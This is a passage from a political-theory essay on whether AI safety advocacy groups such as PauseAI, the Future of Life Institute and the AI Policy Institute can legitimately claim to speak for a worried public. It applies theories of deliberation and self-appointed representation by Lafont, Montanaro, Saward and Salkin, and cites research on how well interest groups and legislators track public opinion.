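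The exercise closest to the activists' subject involved little deliberation. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI, had 1,000 Americans compare pairs of statements about making AI safe and add their own. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) sorts the 136 statements into 15 categories. Advanced AI, which included systems "taking over", came sixth, well behind oversight but ahead of economic harms. A statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons came third from the bottom, and the least popular statement was to let AI "run wild". The organizers had removed a statement that humankind shouldn't be dabbling in AI at all, because they couldn't act on it, so participants couldn't vote for stopping.

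None of these exercises appears to have had a random sample weigh the case for a pause or a ban on superintelligence against the case for carrying on, so their results neither support nor refute the activists' prediction.

### Lafont's objection

If someone did run that poll and the participants came to support a ban, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would say that everyone else still had no reason to accept their conclusion. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that a random sample resembles the public only before it deliberates. Afterwards its members know things that other people don't, and their opinions have changed for reasons that other people haven't considered. Asking the rest of the country to adopt those opinions is asking it to defer blindly. Lafont thinks citizens should be able to see for themselves why a law is reasonable, so democracy requires persuading them.

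A deliberative poll can reverse a majority without changing most opponents' minds. If a sample begins with 60% against a ban and 40% in favor, and the figures are reversed after a weekend, then a third of the opponents changed their minds, assuming nobody moved the other way. A voter who opposes the ban and didn't take part can't infer that she would have switched, and going by these figures, she probably wouldn't have. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support the defense that, because the participants were ordinary people, an ordinary person who did the same work would probably agree with the result.

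Activists are in a weaker position than the participants in such a poll. Nobody chose them at random, and many have thought about AI risk for years, so their opinions are even further from those of the typical voter. They could point out that people defer to experts all the time, for example when they cross a bridge without studying engineering. But engineers largely agree about bridges, whereas the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, a tenth of the Harvard audience's estimate before the talk. Even with a perfect forecast of the danger, people would still have to decide how much economic growth or medical progress to give up to avoid it.

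Lafont thinks organizers can use deliberating citizens to show the public an argument it has overlooked, provided the public remains free to reject it. Handing out leaflets and answering objections also fits her view well. She rejects the kind of shortcut an activist takes by telling a legislator that he should vote for a ban now because voters would support it if they understood the issue.

### Representing an argument

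The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer offer activists a different role. In *Discursive Representation* (2008), they propose that democracies represent discourses as well as people. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions and judgments, and one person may hold several. Researchers could find the discourses on an issue by asking people to rank a set of statements and grouping those who rank them similarly. Someone typical of each group would then join a "Chamber of Discourses", where every relevant discourse should get a hearing regardless of how many people hold it.

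In these terms, an activist could say that she represents the view that AI may escape human control and kill everyone. She wouldn't need to show that most voters hold that view or would come to hold it. She might represent part of what the truck driver from Minnesota thinks, while a trade unionist represents the rest. She could also fairly complain that most of the deliberative exercises seem to have given her view little or no hearing. About a third of adults see a high risk of extinction, so a discourse that includes this risk surely deserves a place in such exercises.

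An activist who claimed to represent a discourse could no longer use the majority as an argument. In a chamber of discourses, someone who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would have the same right to speak, though few people agree with him. Dryzek and Niemeyer can explain why a legislator should listen to the activist, but they don't give the legislator a reason to think that the public agrees with her.

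### When the prediction can fail

If an activist claims that the public would agree with her if it knew more, she has to specify which people she means, which proposal they would support, and what they would have to learn. For example, PauseAI could predict that after a weekend of balanced briefings, most of a random sample of Americans would choose a temporary ban over mandatory standards. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 21% of likely voters chose the ban without any briefing. If support rose to 55% among participants and hardly changed in a control group, PauseAI would be right. If it rose only to 30%, the briefings would have helped PauseAI's cause, but its prediction would be wrong. Supporters and opponents of a ban would both need to approve the briefings beforehand, or the losing side could blame them for the result.

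The claim becomes impossible to refute when the speaker accepts only agreement as proof of understanding. A participant might read the briefings, question the experts and still prefer standards. If an activist answers that he hasn't really grasped the danger, she can say the same about everyone who disagrees, and no result could count against her. She can also protect the claim by asking for another weekend or a better speaker after each disappointment, whereas Burke gave his voters a date. Companies use the same reasoning if they treat every remaining fear of AI as a sign that people need more education.

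Activists who believe that informed people would agree with them may soon have opportunities to test this fairly. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These activists have good reason to ask for superintelligence to be on its agenda, and to say in advance what result would show that they were wrong.

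## Who authorizes an unelected speaker and who can object

If a citizens' assembly supported a ban on superintelligence, its members would be endorsing a policy, not choosing PauseAI or anyone else to speak for the country. Critics of campaign groups have made this point for decades. In 2000, after protesters shut down trade talks in Seattle, The Economist asked "Who elected Oxfam?" The anti-poverty charity was then helping governments and companies design debt relief. The magazine worried that elected governments were answering to groups that were "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". It also doubted that the protesters were helping the world's poor, since higher labor standards might drive factories out of poor countries.

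In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Laura Montanaro uses the term "self-appointed representatives" for people and groups who claim to represent others without holding an elected or appointed office, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Bono. In her view, they represent others only if decision-makers also receive them as representatives, as the World Bank did when it included Oxfam in talks on debt relief. The people they speak for then become "politically present", meaning that decision-makers notice their interests and can take them into account.

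Montanaro thinks that calling Oxfam a lobby group instead of a representative would hold such groups to too low a standard. A lobby group answers to its members and donors, but a representative also has obligations to the people she claims to represent. An activist who says she speaks for worried people therefore can't defend herself by saying that she answers only to her funders.

### Supporters and everyone else

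Montanaro distinguishes two groups that mostly overlap in elections. The authorizing constituency is the people who give a speaker her position, for example by joining her organization or paying for it. The affected constituency is the people the decision would help or harm. A voter in a congressional district normally belongs to both. Oxfam's donors authorize its work, but a farmer in an indebted country has far more at stake in debt relief and may never have heard of Oxfam.

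Without ballots, people can authorize a speaker by joining, donating, volunteering, signing her petition or attending her marches. They can hold her to account by demanding explanations, criticizing her in public, leaving, or supporting a rival. These substitutes for an election help only people who know about the speaker, and some help only people who have something to withhold. They are also unequal, because someone who gives a million dollars can expect more attention than someone who gives ten. In *Unorthodox Representation and Democratic Equality*, Saward asks what can replace equal votes when nobody votes for the speaker.

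Montanaro distinguishes four types of self-appointed representation by whose interests the speaker serves and who can control her. Representation is democratic when the affected people themselves authorize the speaker and can hold her to account. It is surrogate when she gets their interests heard but other people authorize and control her, as when donors in rich countries pay for a charity that helps the poor. It is skewed when she claims to speak for the affected people but serves her own supporters at the affected people's expense. Representation fails when she effectively represents neither group.

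The Montgomery bus boycott came close to the democratic type, although the public never elected King to lead it. For more than a year from December 1955, most of the city's Black bus riders stayed off the buses. Some may have done so partly because they feared their neighbors' disapproval, but the riders could have ended the boycott if enough of them had gone back to the buses. AI safety activists have never asked the worried majority to do anything that would show so clearly whether it accepts them.

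Oxfam's critics usually considered two groups of people, but a campaign to pause AI involves three. The first is the few thousand supporters and donors who authorize PauseAI. The second is the worried majority it cites. The third is everyone a pause would affect, which is the whole population, including a patient waiting for a drug that AI might discover and an enthusiast who thinks the danger is imaginary. An activist could speak faithfully for every worried person and still leave out many of the people her policy would affect.

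Activists have a better claim to speak for worried people abroad than for worried Americans. Montanaro sees self-appointed representatives partly as a response to problems that cross borders. A Kenyan can't vote for the senators who will decide on the Sanders–Casar bill, though an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger her as much as any American. Few people in Washington speak for her, so an unelected campaigner who does so adds a voice that the system lacks. But these groups most often cite the opinions of American voters, who already have elected representatives, and Montanaro warns that speaking for people whom existing institutions serve well can make politics less equal.

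### Acceptance, recognition and duties

In *Making representations*, Saward argues that a claim to speak for others gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. This constituency consists of the people the speaker intends to speak for and anyone else who recognizes the claim as being about them. The conditions matter because people may accept a spokesperson out of fear, or because they have never heard a rival. Saward insists that theorists can study those conditions but can't accept or reject the claim on anyone's behalf.

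Critics reply that a theorist should be able to call a preposterous claim illegitimate before the public has judged it. Hayat (2019), in *Representation as Proposition*, finds Saward's scheme useful for describing claims but thinks it provides no standard for deciding which ones are democratic. Saward answers that his critics imagine a viewpoint outside politics from which to judge it. The more practical difficulty for AI safety activists is that most worried Americans have presumably never heard of PauseAI, so they have neither accepted nor rejected its claim to speak for them. By Saward's test, that claim has no democratic legitimacy yet but could still gain some.

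In *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006), the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argues that someone is a representative if the relevant audience recognizes her as one under its own rules about who is eligible, who makes the selection and how. The United Nations seats ambassadors from dictatorships because their governments sent them, and they represent their countries there even though the citizens had no say. Rehfeld wanted his theory to cover such cases, so he treats legitimacy as a separate question. On his account, an activist can become a representative because a legislator is willing to listen to her, without becoming a democratic one.

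The philosopher Wendy Salkin also begins with the audience, but she draws moral conclusions from the audience's behavior. She studies people who were not chosen through any systematic procedure but whom others treat as speaking for a group. A legislator might treat people this way because the group has authorized them, or for a much worse reason, such as their fame. Salkin (2021) points out in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* that some people take on this role willingly, some acquire it over their own protests, and others don't know they have it.

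Booker T. Washington, one of Salkin's main examples, shows how much power an audience can have. After a speech in Atlanta in 1895, white politicians and newspapers treated him as the spokesman for Black Americans. Many Black Americans admired him, but W. E. B. Du Bois and others thought he conceded far too much on civil rights. They struggled to displace him because white politicians kept consulting him despite their objections. Politicians today could likewise treat whichever AI campaigner asks the least of them as the voice of the worried public.

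In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), Salkin responds to sceptics who find informal representation unauthorized, unaccountable, unequal and even oppressive. She argues that it is permissible if representatives fulfil two sets of duties. "Democracy within" duties concern how they treat the people they represent, which would include consulting them and taking their criticism seriously. "Justice without" duties concern how well they advance the aims of the representation. Salkin adds that these duties sometimes conflict.

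In PauseAI's case, campaigning effectively for the worried majority conflicts with representing their views fairly. Its leaders see a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would support a better means if one came along. But they think a movement needs a single clear demand, because people can't rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. An activist who owes the worried majority only an effective campaign can keep to that demand, but if she also owes them a fair account of their views, she has to tell legislators that most of them would prefer safety standards to a pause.

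Salkin is mainly concerned with oppressed and marginalized groups, for whom an informal representative may be the only way to have any say. A majority of American voters isn't in that position, so unelected representation benefits them less, while its dangers remain.

Suppose a senator starts treating a PauseAI volunteer as the voice of worried voters in her state, though hardly any of them know the volunteer exists. Rehfeld would say the volunteer represents them, because the audience that matters has recognized her. Saward would say she lacks democratic legitimacy until those voters have had a fair chance to accept or refuse her. Salkin would say she has duties to them from the moment the senator treats her as their voice, whether or not she wanted the role. Montanaro would ask who sent her, who could stop her, and whether the voters' interests get a better hearing as a result.

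Suppose thousands of truck drivers choose a spokesman at mass meetings and Congress ignores him. Saward could call the spokesman's claim legitimate, but on Rehfeld's account the spokesman doesn't represent the drivers in Congress. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Rehfeld asks who counts as a representative and Saward asks who deserves to. Activists who cite their access to lawmakers as proof that they speak for the public confuse these questions. ControlAI's 400 briefings show that lawmakers will listen to it, which is at most evidence that they recognize it as a representative.

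### PauseAI

Of the three groups considered here, PauseAI has the best claim to a constituency that authorizes it. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Its French chapter had paid staff and over a hundred paying members. These numbers are small compared with any national electorate, but these supporters gave time or money and can withdraw that support.

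The organization is also cheap to run, having operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October, and it estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to survive. An organization this small doesn't fit the charge that rich donors have bought a mass movement. But a group so close to closing depends heavily on its next donors, and a single large gift could matter more to its future than the views of several hundred volunteers.

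PauseAI's members have limited control over what it demands. Until the end of 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people, whose attendance varied from meeting to meeting, shaped its direction. A small professional executive team has since replaced it. The chief executive, Maxime Fournes, reports to a board that includes the founder, Joep Meindertsma. Senior volunteers and chapter leaders give their views through an advisory council. PauseAI mentions no vote by ordinary members on the leadership or the central demand in its description of this structure, though national chapters may hold their own votes.

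Chapters decide most local matters themselves, but they must adopt PauseAI's mission, values, public positions and code of conduct. They may add to these but not contradict them. The central organization can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. A French member who came to prefer mandatory standards could argue for them inside the organization, but her chapter couldn't campaign for them as an alternative to a pause.

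Such rules are reasonable because a movement that anyone can join needs some protection from people who would turn it towards violence or a different cause, and members who dislike the demand can leave. In Montanaro's terms, leaving is a form of accountability. It works reasonably well for members, who knew what PauseAI wanted when they joined, but it isn't available to the worried majority, who never joined.

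It is harder to say how closely PauseAI's supporters resemble the public. Fournes has worked in machine learning and quantitative finance. The German chapter finds local leaders among its volunteers and through AI safety and effective altruism groups, which attract people who want to use evidence to do as much good as possible. PauseAI's leaders cite research showing that people mostly join movements through someone they already trust. Recruiting this way is effective but tends to bring in people like the existing members. The French chapter may have reached a broader group with its campaign on jobs, which involved six partner organizations and collected more than seventy testimonies.

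People close to PauseAI can question it. When it appealed for funds in 2026, one reader complained publicly that it had said too little about its history with PauseAI US, a separate organization with its own leaders. A staff member replied over the weekend and promised a fuller answer. Another reader asked whether volunteers knew how little money was left. These challenges were fair and got attention, but they came from people who already followed the movement closely enough to read an appeal for funds.

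### The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute

The Future of Life Institute has no comparable membership. Its directors and staff decide what it campaigns for. People can authorize it in a limited way by signing its statements, and more than 30,000 signed the 2023 letter in which it called for a pause. But they endorsed only that letter by signing it, not the institute's later call for a prohibition or its president's slogans about what Americans want.

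Much of the institute's money came from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper, more than a thousand times what PauseAI has had available to spend. A gift that large can free an organization from having to please its donors. It also means that hardly anyone can discipline the institute by withholding money, which is one of the few substitutes for an election.

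The institute's strongest link to the public is its condition of "strong public buy-in". If governments adopted that condition, the people affected would gain power over the decision, but only once the prohibition was in force.

The AI Policy Institute is a think tank, and the voters it surveys don't join it, fund it or choose its director. Answering its questions doesn't authorize it either, since respondents on an opt-in panel may not notice who commissioned the survey. In its report on the AI safety majority, the institute claims only to describe voters. But Salkin's work on unwitting and unwilling representatives suggests that if legislators treat its director as the voice of worried voters, he may still acquire duties to those voters, including a duty to correct legislators who think they want more than the survey found.

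He seems to have met that duty on the question of a ban. The institute published the finding that most voters prefer standards, though he had little reason to hide it, because the institute prefers them too. A better test would come if voters turned against something the institute wanted.

### How a worried voter could object

A person can worry about AI and want strict safety standards but oppose a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, that person would be among the two-thirds who chose standards. Activists who want a ban might still count them among the worried people they speak for.

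Hayat distinguishes between imposing an identity on people and proposing one that they can judge, criticize or reject. Whether activists are proposing or imposing depends on whether the nurse has a workable way to say no. He adds that a theory of democratic representation has to explain where people get the power to answer their representative, rather than assume they have it.

The nurse could write to the organizations. Someone would probably reply, but none of them has to act on a stranger's objection. She could join PauseAI and argue from within, although it campaigns for a pause and she opposes one. She could criticize the groups on social media, where journalists might notice if thousands of others did the same. Or she could start an organization for people who are worried about AI but oppose a ban, though that would take much more time than most nurses have. Du Bois took that route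 in 1905, when he helped found the Niagara Movement as an alternative to Booker T. Washington's leadership.

The nurse would do better to write to her representative in Congress, who needs her vote and is one of the people activists are trying to persuade. A short letter saying "I'm worried about AI, but these groups don't speak for me" would contradict their claim to speak for her. But she won't know there is a claim to contradict unless someone publishes what ControlAI's staff told a lawmaker about her.

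Although the AI Policy Institute has no members, it gives an objector the best hearing, because its published results include her objection along with the answers of hundreds of other respondents. Her objection is anonymous and limited, since she can answer only the questions the institute asks and can't explain herself. Still, legislators who read the full results will learn that people like her exist, which they wouldn't learn from a march.

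Activists could make objecting easier at little cost. PauseAI could publish a regular survey of worried people who don't support it, with their reasons. ControlAI could give lawmakers the polling on standards as well as on bans. Either group could ask a random sample of voters whether they accept it as a spokesperson, and promise to publish the result. These steps would give Saward's constituency something to accept or reject, though they wouldn't amount to an election.

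### Placing the groups in Montanaro's scheme

None of the three groups democratically represents the worried majority, because that majority hasn't authorized any of them and has no reliable way to correct them. This is true however dangerous AI is. PauseAI comes closest to democratic representation when it speaks only for its own volunteers, who chose to join but have little formal control over its leaders.

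It is much harder to decide whether PauseAI's representation of the majority is surrogate or skewed. If advanced AI is likely to kill everyone and only a pause can prevent it, PauseAI is serving people who haven't authorized it, much as a good charity does. If the danger is slight, it is asking the public to give up medical and economic progress because its supporters are afraid. So how people classify PauseAI will depend on whether they already accept its forecast.

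The Future of Life Institute presents the same difficulty and has less authorization. It is probably a surrogate for people everywhere when it argues that superintelligence should require the public's consent, since they would gain a say they now lack. But when its leaders use an American poll to announce what humanity thinks, the representation looks skewed towards the signatories' own conclusions.

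The AI Policy Institute fits the scheme only if decision-makers treat it as the voters' representative. If they do, it is probably a surrogate on binding standards, where its position matches what most voters say they want, but its choice of questions could make it skewed. None of the three is a clear case of failed representation, since each gives at least its own supporters a voice.

These judgments are provisional for another reason. Nuske (2020), in *Who gets to judge?*, combines Saward's and Montanaro's work and argues that the authorizing and affected constituencies should judge a claim to represent others, and that researchers, journalists and political institutions should not. On her view, an outside observer can measure the gap between the two constituencies and examine how the speaker portrays them. The gap is very wide for all three groups, but only the affected constituency can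 say whether it objects.

### Elected officials as rivals

Elected officials can point to the voters who chose them. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence the day after the midterms. Voters in her Arizona district elected her and can vote her out in 2028, whereas only PauseAI's board can remove Maxime Fournes.

A vote carries very little information. Montanaro notes that political scientists often call it a blunt instrument, because a voter has only one vote to respond to a party's whole platform. If an election involves ten issues with two sides each, a voter could hold any of 1,024 combinations of positions, but with two candidates she can choose between only two. A party can also win a legislature without winning most of the votes if each district's seat goes to the candidate with the most votes there.

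President Trump and Ansari both hold office legitimately, but neither can say that the public chose their AI policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, so Trump can fairly say he told voters he favored lighter regulation. But he won just under half of the popular vote, in an election about prices and immigration in which pollsters rarely asked about AI. Two years later, voters gave Congress to a party in which some prominent members want a ban, but most voters were again thinking about the economy.

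Officials don't need to claim that the public agrees with them, because their authority extends to questions that voters never considered. Ansari may vote for a ban even if most of her constituents prefer standards, provided she is willing to answer to them afterwards. An activist has no such authority, so if she says the public agrees with her, she needs evidence that it supports that particular policy.

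Elections are also a weak check on how officials handle AI. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so an official can ignore the majority's wish for safety standards at little risk. American officials aren't accountable at all to people outside the United States. Activists can partly make up for this by following bills that most people don't have time to read, publicizing how legislators voted, and reminding them that the majority exists. This work serves democracy, and activists can do it without claiming to represent anyone.

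### How well groups and politicians track opinion

American campaign groups have not generally wanted what the public wants, so their record gives AI safety activists little support for claiming to speak for a majority. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes on which pollsters had surveyed Americans between 1981 and 2002. The correlation between average citizens' preferences and the overall position of interest groups was close to zero, at 0.04. It was 0.12 for groups with a mass membership and −0.10 for business groups, so mass-membership groups were a slightly better guide to public opinion, but not a good one.

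European research is a little more encouraging. In *Public Voices in the Heavenly Chorus?* (2019), Linda Flöthe and Anne Rasmussen compared groups' positions with public opinion on 50 policy issues in five West European countries. Citizen groups' positions tended to have more public support than business groups' positions, but the difference was modest, so you can't tell from a group's type whether the public agrees with it. AI safety groups, for example, all campaign against the same danger, but when pollsters offer people both policies, the AI Policy Institute's preferred policy gets far more support than PauseAI's.

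Politicians don't always know what their constituents want either. In surveys from 2012 and 2014, 3,765 American state politicians estimated support for various policies in their own districts. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, compared these guesses with estimates based on polls of the public. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors. Even in the same district, Republicans and Democrats guessed differently.

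Broockman and Skovron suspect that the error comes partly from who contacts legislators. Republican citizens had been especially likely to do so in those years, particularly when the legislator was also a Republican, so politicians may have assumed that the people they heard from were typical of their constituents. The issues studied didn't include AI, and the error might well run in a different direction there, but the explanation would apply to any subject on which one side contacts legislators more than the other.

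If technology companies' lobbyists have persuaded legislators that voters want AI to move fast, activists have a good argument for telling them otherwise. Elected officials' own impressions of what voters want are no substitute for a poll. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes, surveyed senior congressional staff and found that those who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted.

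Activists can distort the worried majority's views too. PauseAI and ControlAI both offer tools that help supporters write to their representatives. PauseAI's takes less than a minute to use, and its first coordinated campaign produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. The senders are constituents expressing their own opinions, but worried people who prefer standards to a pause have no similar tool and little reason to write. A legislator who treated the emails as representative of everyone worried about AI would therefore greatly overestimate support for a pause.

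Activists also cannot assume that publishing accurate polls will correct this. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators access to data on their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at the data, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. Politicians may want a different kind of evidence. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed to see more public support. Polls had been reporting worried majorities for almost three years by then, so she presumably meant people who would contact her themselves.
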